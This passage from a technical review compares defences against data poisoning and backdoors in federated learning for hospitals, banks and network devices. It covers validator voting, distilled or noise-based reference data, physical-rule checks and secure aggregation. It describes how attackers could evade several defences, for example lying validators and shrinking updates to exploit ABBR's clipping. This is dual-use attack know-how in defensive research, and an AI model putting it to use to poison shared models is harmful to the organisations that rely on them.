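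The threshold can also catch honest clients. By definition, half the losses lie further from the median than the MAD, so if they spread evenly in both directions, a quarter of the updates exceed the threshold even when every client is honest. In the experiments without an attack, FedReview's accuracy still stayed within a percentage point of plain averaging. The effect could matter if the same unusual client's updates always exceeded the threshold.

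### Looking inside the model

A carefully made backdoor may leave the model's answers on clean inputs unchanged. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) argue in *CrowdGuard* that such a backdoor must still change how some neurons behave, so their validators examine every layer of the network, not just its answers.

1. The clients send their models, encrypted, to a secure area of the server's processor. From there the models go to similar areas, called enclaves, on the machines of all the clients in that round. The enclave keeps the models hidden from the machine's owner.
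2. Each enclave runs every model on its owner's data and measures how far the output of each layer has moved from that of the current shared model. It uses the change in its owner's own model as a yardstick.
3. Statistical tests look for models that stand out. If there are any, the enclave splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as suspicious and tests the rest again.
4. The server groups clients whose votes are similar, discards the smaller group and settles the verdict by majority among the rest.

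Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and kept every honest one in a wide range of tests on datasets including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In some tests, the clients had very different data. If that result held for medical data, it would solve the specialist centre's problem, because the centre's model would look unusual without looking backdoored.

### Validators who lie

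The simplest way for a malicious client to lie is to approve its own update. FedReview prevents this by choosing reviewers who did not train, and a SpyShield tester never belongs to the group it tests. In CrowdGuard, clients vote on their own models, but each has only one vote. These rules are enough against a lone attacker, but two attackers can still vote for each other.

All five defences therefore need an honest majority, as the rules that compare updates do. In BaFFLe, even that is not enough, because some honest validators will miss the attack. Let $n$ be the number of validators, $m$ the number of liars and $\rho$ the share of honest validators who fail to notice a poisoned model. The honest validators who do notice must outnumber the liars:

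$$(1-\rho)(n-m) > m$$

In the tests with attackers who knew about the defence, up to half of the validators missed the poisoning. With ten validators and $\rho$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the formula allows three liars. Andreina and colleagues calculated this limit but did not test it with lying validators, and it looks optimistic. If the server requires only three votes to reject a model, three liars can reject a good one, so it must require at least four. With four, the liars need only one false alarm from an honest client to reject a good model. With five, as in the main tests, five of the seven honest clients have to notice an attack.

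A server that draws reviewers at random can by chance pick too many malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues found that FedReview usually removed every poisoned update as long as fewer than half of the reviewers lied. They calculate that if 20% of clients are malicious and there are ten reviewers, honest reviewers will at least equal the liars more than 99% of the time. But that figure includes ties, in which there are already too many liars. With 100 clients, liars make up half of the reviewers or more in about one round in 40, or two or three times in the 100 rounds of the experiments. Later rounds can repair a brief loss of accuracy, but a backdoor might survive them.

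FLShield has the best evidence on validators that lie strategically. Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks in which malicious validators adjust their reports to favour poisoned updates while staying close to what honest validators would report. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the server caught 90% of poisoned updates, and the backdoor succeeded 2.5% of the time. Without the filter for unusual reports, the server caught only 10% of poisoned updates in a label-flipping test, and the model recognised 16% of the attacked class instead of 83%.

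SpyShield's filter looks easier to fool. It removes testers who report low scores, so a malicious tester could pass by giving poisoned models excellent scores and unpoisoned ones slightly lower scores. Some of the malicious testers in the experiments had wrong labels in their test data, which produces low scores, but none chose their scores strategically.

CrowdGuard's hardware proves that the enclave ran the right program, but this does not guarantee an honest vote either. The enclave's owner supplies the data, and a malicious owner can supply data that make a poisoned model look normal. Rieger and colleagues rely on grouping the votes to deal with this.

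### Honest validators who lack the evidence

A clinic that never sees children cannot tell whether a model has become worse at reading their scans. It will probably vote to accept the model, which weakens the defence. Clinics may also reject a good update that improves the model on children but makes it slightly worse on adults, because most of them will see only the harm.

The defences try to reduce this effect by treating each class separately. FedReview's reviewers use a sample with equal numbers from each class when clients' data differ, and Zheng and colleagues report that accuracy then fell by only 2–4% in most settings. FLShield's validators leave a class blank if they have too few examples of it, and the server estimates the missing value from the other reports. In Kabir and colleagues' tests, honest validators with different mixes of classes still gave very similar reports, so the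 estimates worked well.

But every validator in one of the two set-ups had at least some examples of each class, since half of its data came from classes other than its main one. The result is therefore weak evidence about a disease that only one hospital treats. The server would estimate the other nine reports, and it might then discard the only report based on real patients because it differs from the estimates. The first company to encounter a new network attack would have the same problem, because it could recognise a useful update but would have only one vote.

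### What other clients receive, and what it costs

Validation gives other clients access to models they would otherwise never see.

| Defence | What each validator receives per round | What protects the client behind a model |
|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | The new shared model and about 20 earlier ones | Only shared models leave the server |
| FLShield | Some of the blended models | One client contributes 25% of the main change in a blend |
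| SpyShield | 33 or 49 blended models, with 100 clients | Blending, although one client supplies 75% |
| FedReview | Ten individual updates, or 30 on FEMNIST | Nothing that Zheng and colleagues describe |
| CrowdGuard | One model from each client in the round | Enclaves |

Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 pictures from their blends. The results were unrecognisable, even when the attacker knew the labels and some internal statistics of the network. Blending was also necessary for detection, because FLShield failed when validators tested the clients' models directly. A single client's model generalises poorly to other clients' data, so it is hard to tell from a poisoned one. Elgharieb and colleagues also argue that blending protects the training data, but they report no attempt at reconstruction, and one client's model makes up three times as large a share of their blends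 as it does in FLShield.

BaFFLe is the most private of the five without special hardware, since clients receive the shared model anyway. However, they must also download a history of earlier versions. With models of about 10 MB, this comes to around 200 MB for each selected client. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 MB. Clients that take part again soon afterwards need only the versions they are missing.

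CrowdGuard's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Ten clients that all test one another's models need 100 transfers per round, and 20 clients need 400. Testing 20 models inside an enclave took 29.5 seconds on average.

### Hospitals, banks and small devices

Ten hospitals are a good match for this approach because they have labelled data and staff. In EXAM and FeTS, hospitals already validated shared models on their own patients' data. CrowdGuard seems the most suitable of the five defences, and Rieger and colleagues name FeTS as the kind of project they have in mind. A hospital server can easily handle half a minute of testing, though a network that outlines tumours in three dimensions would take longer to test than one that classifies small images. A contract could require each hospital to keep the scans it used so that an auditor can repeat a disputed vote.

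Having few clients weakens the statistics. One of CrowdGuard's checks flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but no value in a set of ten can be that far away, so this check would never flag anything, though CrowdGuard's other checks still could. FedReview suits a group of ten hospitals less well, because five would have to stop training to review the other five.

The main obstacle for rival banks is that they would see one another's models. A bank that received a competitor's update could run test payments through the resulting model and learn which kinds of fraud the competitor had recently discovered. It might also vote against a useful update to keep the shared model from serving the competitor's customers better. BaFFLe avoids both problems, and it works when the server sees only the sum of the updates, as in the design for Swift's trial. It still needs another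 way to find and remove a bank that spoils every round.

Late labels are a problem for any of these defences in finance. When one bank's update trains the model to detect a new type of fraud, the other banks may still have similar payments labelled as legitimate. The better model then appears to make more mistakes on their data, so those banks vote against it. FLShield's good result on consumer loans does not show whether it would avoid this problem, because the experiment was about loan outcomes, not fraud that banks have yet to discover.

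Small network devices are the least suited to client-side validation. A thermostat has little memory, probably has no enclave large enough for CrowdGuard, and cannot label its own traffic. It could count how often a new detector raises alarms on traffic presumed to be normal, but that would not reveal a backdoor that makes the detector miss attacks. SpyShield's full scheme would give each of 1,000 clients 333 models to test. Elgharieb and colleagues suggest stopping at 33, which is still far too many for a thermostat. Gateways or the manufacturer could do the testing instead, but a manufacturer that tests with devices in its own laboratory has in effect built a root dataset.

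## Defences that build a substitute for the missing dataset

A server that lacks clean examples and does not want to rely on its clients' votes can check the clients' models against a substitute. Researchers have tried artificial examples, a single real example per class, random noise and, for water plants, the laws of physics. None of these fully replaces a root dataset that is free of tampering, correctly labelled, representative, current and outside the clients' control, but each makes some of those conditions easier to meet.

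### Examples distilled from training

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to expect a server to hold data that reflect its clients' data, although one of them, Minghong Fang, helped to invent FLTrust. Their defence, SafeFL, makes examples from the sequence of shared models, which every server already has.

1. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into groups of similar ones and averages only the largest group. It saves every shared model that results.
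2. The server then creates 100 artificial examples, making up both the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$. It picks a saved model $w^\alpha$ at random and trains it on these examples for 15 steps, which gives a model $\hat w$. It compares $\hat w$ with $w^{\alpha+15}$, the model it saved 15 rounds later, and adjusts $X$ and $Y$ to reduce $\|\hat w - w^{\alpha+15}\|^2$. It repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times.
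3. In every later round, the server computes the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples and leaves out clients whose loss looks suspicious.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $w$ predicts $y = wx$, each training step changes $w$ by $0.2x(y - wx)$, and the server has saved the successive values 0, 0.5 and 0.9 for $w$. An artificial example with $x = 1$ and $y = 2.5$ moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, as the clients' real data did. An example with $x = 5$ and $y = 0.5$ also moves $w$ to 0.5, but then to −1.5, so the server would reject it. The artificial example only has to have the same effect on training as the clients' data, which may consist of thousands of records, none of them with these values.

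SafeFL has two ways to exclude clients. The median variant drops every client whose loss is above the median. The clustering variant groups the clients by loss and keeps the largest group.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 30 of 100 clients are malicious. The first figure is the final model's accuracy, and the second, where there is one, is the backdoor's success rate. The trim attack is untargeted. In the distributed backdoor attack, the attackers split the trigger among themselves.

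| Attack | FLTrust | FLAME | SafeFL, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Trim attack | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Scaling attack | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.03 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.05 |

SafeFL did better than FLTrust throughout, but against the two backdoors it was barely better than FLAME, which needs no examples. FLTrust also did far worse here than in its original tests, where the scaling attack's backdoor worked at most 3% of the time, so the comparison depends a lot on the set-up.

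Dou and colleagues used five image datasets and eleven attacks. In the main tests, which covered six of the attacks, the clustering variant correctly classified at least 94% of clients as honest or malicious on every dataset. They report similarly good results for the other five attacks, which include three newer backdoors.

The figures for the median variant cannot all be right, because it flags half of the clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues state. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it must flag at least 20 honest ones, so it can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. Their table gives 87% to 100%. With no attackers, it should classify about half correctly, but the table gives 92% to 99%. The clustering variant has no such limit, but its figures come from the same experiments, so they may also be wrong.

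#### Trust in the early rounds

SafeFL still depends on an honest majority, especially at the start. If attackers make up the largest group in the first 25 rounds, the server saves the models they shaped and builds its examples from those. The clustering variant also depends on a majority in each later round, because it treats the largest group of losses as honest. Dou and colleagues tested up to 40% malicious clients, equivalent to two hospitals in a federation of five, and consider higher shares impractical.

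An honest specialist centre could also fall outside the largest group. The artificial examples would then not reflect its patients, so its later models might have a high loss on them. In one test with large differences between clients, each client had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and SafeFL's clustering variant still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly. But about 30 of the 100 clients had each class, so no client had a class that all the others lacked.

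An attacker who knows the method could approximate the reference. The server sends each shared model to the clients, so a client that takes part from the beginning receives nearly the same sequence of models and can distil similar examples from it. The client could then train a harmful model that has a low loss on those examples.

SafeFL therefore relaxes the need for representative data and removes the work of collecting and labelling them, but clients can still influence the reference dataset. The dataset also does not stay current, because the server builds it once and keeps it for the remaining rounds, up to about 1,970 in these tests. A bank would judge this year's fraud updates against examples distilled from the start of the project. The examples also derive from clients' records, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing and using the models might expose sensitive information.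 They did not test SafeFL on medical images, payments or network traffic.

#### Generative models

A server can also train a generative model to produce the missing data. In PDGAN, a defence Ying Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2019, the server reconstructs training data from the clients' updates using a generative adversarial network. One part of this network makes examples, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The server then removes clients whose models perform badly on the reconstructed data. Zhao and colleagues tested PDGAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

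Such a generator learns from the clients, so, like SafeFL, it is vulnerable to poisoning by them. It also comes closer to reproducing their records, so a hospital would probably find it harder to accept than abstract examples that merely have the right effect on training.

A generator trained elsewhere, for instance on public scans, would be outside the clients' control. But its images would reflect the age and gaps of the public collection, and someone would have to check that an image generated as "tumour" really shows one. Artificial payments like those in Swift's trial don't need that check, but they cover only the kinds of fraud their creator thought of.

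### One example per class

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still uses real data at the server, but only one example per class. That is too few to measure accuracy, since a model with two classes could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. FedGraM instead measures how far apart a client's model places the examples of different classes.

A neural network's earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layers turn the embedding into a decision. A good model gives a tumour scan and a clear scan very different embeddings. The server runs its examples through a client's model, scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine between every pair. These cosines form a table called the Gram matrix, $G$. For $K$ classes, its size is

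$$\|G\| = \sqrt{K + 2\sum_{x<y}\cos^2\theta_{xy}}$$

where $\theta_{xy}$ is the angle between the embeddings of classes $x$ and $y$. With two classes, a model that places them at right angles scores $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. If the cosine is 0.8, the score is 1.81. The server drops the 30% of clients with the highest scores and averages the rest.

In the main experiments, the server drew 50 of 500 clients per round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 72% and 74% under three untargeted attacks, whether 5% or 15% of clients were malicious. With the trimmed mean, accuracy fell to 49% in the worst case. Wu and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy reached during training, so a later collapse would not appear in these figures.

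The score does not depend on the labels of the reference examples. Swapping the labels on the two scans leaves $\|G\|$ unchanged, so FedGraM tolerates some labelling mistakes that would ruin FLTrust. But for the same reason, the score does not measure whether a model gives the right diagnosis. An attacker who altered only the last layers would get the same score as an honest client.

Wu and colleagues tested a different attack by someone who knows the defence. The malicious clients trained their models to spread all embeddings apart, whatever their class, without trying to classify inputs correctly. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) reached during training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

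| Dataset | Differences between clients | Filter, then plain averaging | Filter, then trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 22 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 41 | 66 |
| SVHN | Small | 35 | 93 |
| SVHN | Large | 44 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 5 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Large | 12 | 38 |

With plain averaging, the attack got through the filter and badly damaged the model. The trimmed mean repaired most of the damage, because models that evade the filter in this way differ a lot from honest ones. But the trimmed mean again assumes that most clients are honest and that clients are similar.

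#### Who supplies the examples

Wu and colleagues suggest that one of the data owners could act as the server and collect the examples, or that all clients could contribute to a shared, public set. In their experiments, they took the examples from the clients' own data, as FLTrust's inventors did.

Needing so few scans removes much of the legal difficulty for hospitals. A model that sorts scans into "tumour" and "clear" needs only two, and two patients can give permission. A clinician can label the scans in minutes and replace them when the hospitals change scanners. However, one tumour may not represent every kind of tumour, and all the experiments described here used ten or 100 classes. With two classes, the score depends on a single angle. The formula also squares the cosine, so a model that places the two classes in exactly opposite directions gets the worst possible score. This cannot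 happen in networks whose embeddings contain no negative numbers, but an operator would have to check that the network is of this kind.

Bank staff could write one example of a legitimate payment and one of a fraudulent payment themselves, which would avoid both secrecy rules and late labels. Again, a single example would have to represent all fraud.

Intrusion detection has more classes, and the server will have no examples of new attacks. When the server had examples of only some classes, FedGraM withstood certain attacks, but on all three datasets it failed to stop MinSum, an attack whose updates stay close to honest ones.

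Letting clients supply the examples is risky when there are so few. If ten hospitals each supply the example for one of ten classes, a single malicious hospital can affect nine of the 45 pairs. If the reference set is public, that hospital would also know all of it.

FedGraM also drops three of ten hospitals in every round, even when all are honest. Wu and colleagues report that it works in smaller federations too, but they tested it only on ordinary photographs and mostly against untargeted attacks.

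### Random noise

In *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025), the server feeds random noise, rather than examples, into each client's model and records every neuron's average response. It does the same with the current shared model, then trains an autoencoder to reproduce the shared model's responses. If the autoencoder reproduces a client's responses badly, the client's model has changed in an unusual way. DeepSight also uses random inputs, but it compares only the models' outputs, while FedNIA covers every layer.

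Noise does not have to meet most of the conditions that a root dataset does. It has no labels to get wrong, nobody has to collect it, and the server can generate new noise in every round. The method would work just as well on payments or network flows as on images. But the reference is the shared model's response to the noise, and the clients built the shared model. If they have already poisoned it, the server will compare their new models with a poisoned reference.

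The server removes clients whose reconstruction error is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average. This creates a problem in small federations. Suppose a share $p$ of clients are malicious and have the same high error, while all honest clients have the same low one. The attackers' error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the average, however extreme their models are. For one attacker among 50 clients this is 7, so the server can easily detect it. For two attackers among ten hospitals it is 2, and for three it is about 1.5. A server that expects three attackers must therefore set $\lambda$ below 1.5, and ordinary differences between honest hospitals could then exceed the threshold.

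Hallaji and colleagues assume that attackers are a minority. They simulated 50 clients, 2% to 20% of them malicious, using images of handwritten characters and clothing, and report that FedNIA worked against corrupted inputs, flipped labels and backdoors. They gave each client an equal number of examples drawn at random, which should produce very similar datasets, although they describe the clients' data as highly imbalanced. If 50 clients share the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, for instance, each has about 120 pictures of every class, give or take ten. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a children's hospital, or about the three sectors generally.

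The simulated attackers also did not know how the server combined or checked the updates. An attacker who knew this could feed noise into its own model before sending it, and adjust the model until it responded to the noise much as the shared model did. A backdoored model may need little adjustment, because random noise is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### The laws of physics

Data from water plants can be checked against physical rules, which no client can change. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies plants that jointly train an anomaly detector on normal sensor readings, to catch attacks on their equipment. A malicious plant can train the detector to ignore an attack by including recordings of that attack in its "normal" data. The defence therefore checks each plant's data before counting its update, and admits only plants whose readings obey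 the physical rules.

One kind of rule links equipment to flow: a running pump should move about its usual amount of water, and a stopped pump should move none. The other kind applies conservation of mass. If water enters a tank with a base of two square metres at 7.2 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 3.6, the tank gains 0.005 cubic metres in five seconds, so the level should rise by 2.5 millimetres.

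Software finds the rules in a recording of attack-free operation and sets a tolerance for each. The server excludes a plant for the round if more than 1% of the rows in its training data break a rule.

The table shows results for SWaT (a small working treatment plant built for research), WADI (a similar testbed for water distribution) and BATADAL (a simulated city network). Replayed batches contain recordings of real attacks. Adjusted batches contain the same recordings, but an attacker who knows the rules has changed the sensor readings to obey them.

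| Record | Rules | Honest datasets rejected | Recorded attacks that break a rule | Replayed batches admitted | Adjusted batches admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 5 | 0 of 10 | 12 of 35 | 24 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| SWaT | 9 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 35 | 3 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| WADI | 7 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| BATADAL | 10 | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The check rejected no honest data, and with enough rules it caught nearly all unadjusted attack recordings. An attacker who adjusted the recordings to pass the check got most of them through on SWaT and all of them through on BATADAL, but adjusting weakens the poison. On SWaT, with plain averaging and three of ten plants malicious, poisoning without the check lowered detection of the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points in the runs where it did measurable harm. With nine rules, the check and the need to adjust together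 removed 82% of that loss. The detector's overall F1-score did not fall even without the check, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

FLTrust, with a root dataset from the same plant, limited the damage about as well without any physical rules. Nijsse and colleagues present the rules as a replacement for such a dataset, but finding them took six times as much clean data as FLTrust received (30% of the attack-free recording, compared with 5%). The advantage is that the server needs only the finished rules, though whoever supplies the recording must still be sure that it contains no attack.

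The researchers also added four of the nine SWaT rules after the first five had missed a ten-hour attack, so the result for nine rules is somewhat optimistic. With only the first five rules, excluding plants brought no significant benefit beyond that of forcing attackers to adjust their data. All ten simulated plants were stretches of one plant's recording, so the study does not show how well the check would work on plants of different designs.

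#### Proving it without showing the data

A plant would not want to send its readings to the server for checking, so Nijsse and colleagues let it produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The plant first commits to 1,024 rows of data. The server picks 32 at random, and the plant proves that at most one of them breaks a rule. Producing the proof took 12 seconds on an ordinary computer, and the server checked it in 0.3 seconds. The check passed honest data 98.5% of the time and caught unadjusted attack recordings 99.8% of the time.

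The proof covers the data but not the training. A malicious plant can prove that an honest batch obeys the rules and then train on a different batch, which it doesn't need to adjust to fit them. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. A plant can also train on honest data and then tamper with the update. The check let through every such attack, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule.

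### Medicine, payments and network traffic

Of these four studies, only Nijsse and colleagues' uses data from one of the three sectors, and its sensor readings from a water plant are a special case of intrusion detection. The method can fail even on other industrial equipment. On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak rules, and the server admitted every batch, including fabricated ones.

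Medicine, payments and general network traffic have some exact relations of their own. The table gives an example from each field, along with poisoned data that would still satisfy the relation.

| Data | Relation | Poisoned data that obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | The voltage in lead II equals that in lead I plus that in lead III | Real recordings with the wrong diagnosis |
| Payments | The opening balance plus money in, minus money out, equals the closing balance | Real frauds marked as legitimate |
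| Network flows | Total bytes equal the number of packets times the average packet size | Real attacks marked as benign |

These relations could expose careless fabrication, since a hospital that invented each lead of an electrocardiogram separately would break the first one. But they connect measurements with one another, not with the label. In a water plant, a rule can reveal that the "normal" data contain an attack, because many attacks contradict the plant's physics, for instance when an intruder falsifies the reading of a tank's level. No comparable law connects a scan with its diagnosis. Fraudulent payments move real money and balance like any others, and hostile packets have to follow the network's rules to arrive.

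A federation could also reject invented payments between banks, because both banks record real ones. A malicious bank that invented such payments to train on would need matching entries at an honest bank. This check would require a lawful way for the banks to compare their records, and it would not catch a real payment with a false label.

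## When privacy protection also hides the updates

Most defences, with or without a root dataset, require the server to inspect each client's update. But a federation that keeps scans or payment records from the server may want to hide the updates too, because they can reveal something about the data used to compute them.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, measured how much a server could learn from hospitals' updates. Four hospitals with 79 patients in total trained a model that turns MRI scans of the brain into synthetic CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. When the researchers tried to reconstruct MRI images from the updates, they got only the rough shape of a head. But an attacker who already had a scan could tell whether a given hospital had trained on it, scoring between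 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This could reveal that the person scanned was a patient at that hospital.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation prevents this attack by giving the server only the sum of the updates. The three hospitals in the first section had updates of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.5. In this example, each multiplies its update by its share of the data before sending it. Each pair also agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its weighted update and the other subtracts from its own. Here A and B agree on 5, A and C on −2, and B and C on 3.

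| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | +5 − 2 | 3.12 |
| B | 0.03 | −5 + 3 | −1.97 |
| C | −0.05 | +2 − 3 | −1.05 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The server gets the same total as before, but it cannot learn anything about any one hospital from the numbers it receives. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range and use arithmetic that wraps around, so the server cannot infer anything from even a very large masked number. They also need a way to remove the masks of a client that drops out. The protection is limited in a small group, because if A and B pool what they know, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover C's.

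If C is malicious and sends −6.5 instead of −0.5, the server receives −1.65 from it instead of −1.05, and both look like random numbers. The total falls to −0.50. The server may notice that the model has got worse, but it cannot tell who was responsible.

| Defence | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Testing each client's model on a root dataset (FedVal, WeiDetect) | Stops working |
| Comparing each update with the server's own (FLTrust) | Stops working |
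| Comparing updates with one another (Krum, trimmed mean, median, FLAME, GShield) | Stops working |
| Checking each model against a substitute dataset or noise (SafeFL, FedGraM, FedNIA) | Stops working |
| Sending clients' individual or blended models to other clients (FedReview, FLShield, SpyShield) | Stops working |
| Letting clients vote on the shared model (BaFFLe) | Still works |
| Checking the training data (the water plants' physical rules) | Still works, but does not cover the update |

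A server with a root dataset could still test the combined model and reject a bad round. But, as with BaFFLe, an attacker that took part in every round could stop training. A clean dataset is therefore not enough if the federation also hides its updates.

### Proving that an update is within limits

A client can prove that its hidden update obeys a rule, using the same kind of zero-knowledge proof as the water plants. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) has each client prove that its update vector is no longer than a set limit and that no single entry is too large. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails. In some earlier systems it had to abandon the whole round, so attackers could easily stop training.

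*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds proofs about the masks as well, so the server can identify a client whose masks do not match those of its partners.

The proofs are slow to produce. On one core of a laptop-class processor, an Armadillo client needed about one second for a model with 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. Raggio and colleagues' model has about 27 million, so if the time kept growing in proportion, each hospital would need about seven hours per round. Armadillo is meant for small models on large numbers of phones. Its tested configuration also relies on a committee of 512 clients to help with decryption, which a group of ten banks could not form.

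A malicious client can still send any harmful update within the length limit. As with any such limit, this matters much less among thousands of phones than among five hospitals.

Stronger aggregation rules, such as the median, are harder to prove. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that even comparing two hidden numbers takes a lot of computation. The steps must be the same whatever the numbers are, or they would reveal information. A median needs many such comparisons for every parameter.

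Their own system avoids medians and instead excludes updates whose direction differs too much from the sum of all updates. It also proves to the clients that the server did this correctly. The proofs took minutes, and poisoning lowered accuracy by less than 4% on average. But the server sees every update, so the system doesn't stop it from trying to infer clients' private data.

### Splitting the updates between two servers

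*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide updates from two servers while still letting them compare the updates. Each client splits every parameter into two random numbers that add up to the true value, for instance 0.2 into 7.3 and −7.1. It sends one number to each server, so neither server can work out the value from its number alone.

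The servers can add hidden values without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication. Measuring the distance between two models takes one multiplication per parameter, and a rule such as FLAME needs the distance between every pair of clients. Zhang and colleagues' framework, ABBR, shortens the models before comparing them.

1. The servers generate the same random table of +1s and −1s. They use it to turn each hidden model into a much shorter list, in which every entry is the sum of all the parameters with random signs. This takes only additions. For 32 clients, the list has 2,332 entries in place of 11 million.
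2. They compute distances between the short lists and run the filtering rule on them. Random projection, as mathematicians call the first step, roughly preserves distances, so clients that were far apart usually stay far apart.
3. Some attackers may get through because the distances are only approximate. If an accepted update is longer than the median, the servers shrink it to the length of the shortest update in the round.
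4. They add up the accepted models at full size and reveal only the total.

The table compares ABBR with running FLAME directly on hidden models, for a network with 11 million parameters. It gives the time per round and the amount of data the servers exchange.

| Clients | Direct method: time | Direct method: data | ABBR: time | ABBR: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 minutes | 1,175 GB | 25 seconds | 0.3 GB |
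| 16 | 65 minutes | 4,435 GB | 57 seconds | 0.9 GB |
| 32 | 4.1 hours | 17,217 GB | 133 seconds | 3.7 GB |

Most of ABBR's time goes into preparing random numbers, which the servers can do before the updates arrive. The rest took about seven seconds with 32 clients.

These times come from two processes on one machine, and the direct method's time is too short for the network speed that the paper gives. At 812 megabits per second, sending 17,217 GB would take almost two days, so the direct method would probably be even slower between real organisations. ABBR's traffic fits the stated speed, but longer delays between distant servers would slow it down too.

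#### Attacks on ABBR

Zhang and colleagues tested the filtering rules with and without ABBR's changes. Two of the ten clients participating in each round were malicious. Each cell shows the backdoor's success rate, then the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, both in percent. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. In the constrain-and-scale attack, malicious clients keep their models close to honest ones.

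| Rule | Attack | Original rule | With ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Distributed backdoor | 2.1 / 79.9 | 2.0 / 80.0 |
| FLAME | Constrain-and-scale | 2.1 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 80.0 |
| FLAME | Distributed backdoor | 2.2 / 79.4 | 2.1 / 79.7 |
| FoolsGold | Constrain-and-scale | 92.0 / 74.7 | 2.7 / 79.1 |
| FoolsGold | Distributed backdoor | 93.0 / 53.9 | 5.2 / 79.1 |

Shortening the models hardly affected Multi-Krum or FLAME. FoolsGold improved greatly, but only because ABBR shrank the malicious updates, which the filter still accepted. Without an attack, ABBR lowered FLAME's accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%, and a longer list recovered more than half of the loss.

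ABBR also withstood two attacks by clients that knew the rule and every honest client's model. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, accuracy stayed above 81%, compared with 10% for an undefended model. Zhang and colleagues ran all the attack experiments without the encryption, to save time, and started from well-trained models. The two informed attacks aimed only to lower accuracy, so it is unclear how well ABBR would resist a backdoor designed to evade it.

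The third step looks easy to exploit. The servers take the shortest update from all clients, including those the filter rejects, so a malicious client can set the length by returning the model almost unchanged. In the earlier example, the honest hospitals sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. If the attacker sends 0.01 and the filter accepts everyone, the servers shrink the 1.1 and the 3.0 to 0.01. The average is then about 0.39, compared with 1.5 for the honest hospitals alone, and the specialist centre again loses nearly all its influence.

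The random table must also stay secret until clients have submitted their updates. Many different changes to an 11-million-parameter model produce the same 2,332 sums, so a client that knew the table could make a large change that does not show in the sums. A single dishonest server could leak the table. ABBR assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

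Ma and colleagues doubt that organisations can meet the condition about servers. A company that runs both servers can hardly keep them isolated, and using an outside partner adds cost and risk. A consortium may find it easier, since two universities or two member hospitals could run one server each.

#### What else can run on hidden updates

Other defences can also check updates that stay hidden. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention PRFL, which runs FLTrust on hidden updates but still needs a root dataset. *SLVR* (2025) tests each client's model on other clients' validation data while keeping the models and data secret. Rival banks could check one another's updates without seeing them, but a malicious bank could still supply misleading validation data.

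Encryption does not protect a client's update if the result itself reveals it. Krum adopts a single client's update, and all clients receive the new shared model, so they can work out that update by subtracting the old model from the new one. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) found that robust rules could make training data easier to reconstruct than it would be with no defence.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest a less demanding compromise in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. The server divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. The researchers say this fits naturally with secure aggregation, which would hide the individual updates within each group. The method suits large federations, but in a small one a few attackers can poison most of the averages. If ten hospitals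 are randomly paired and three are malicious, there is a two-thirds chance that three of the five pairs contain an attacker.

### Protected hardware

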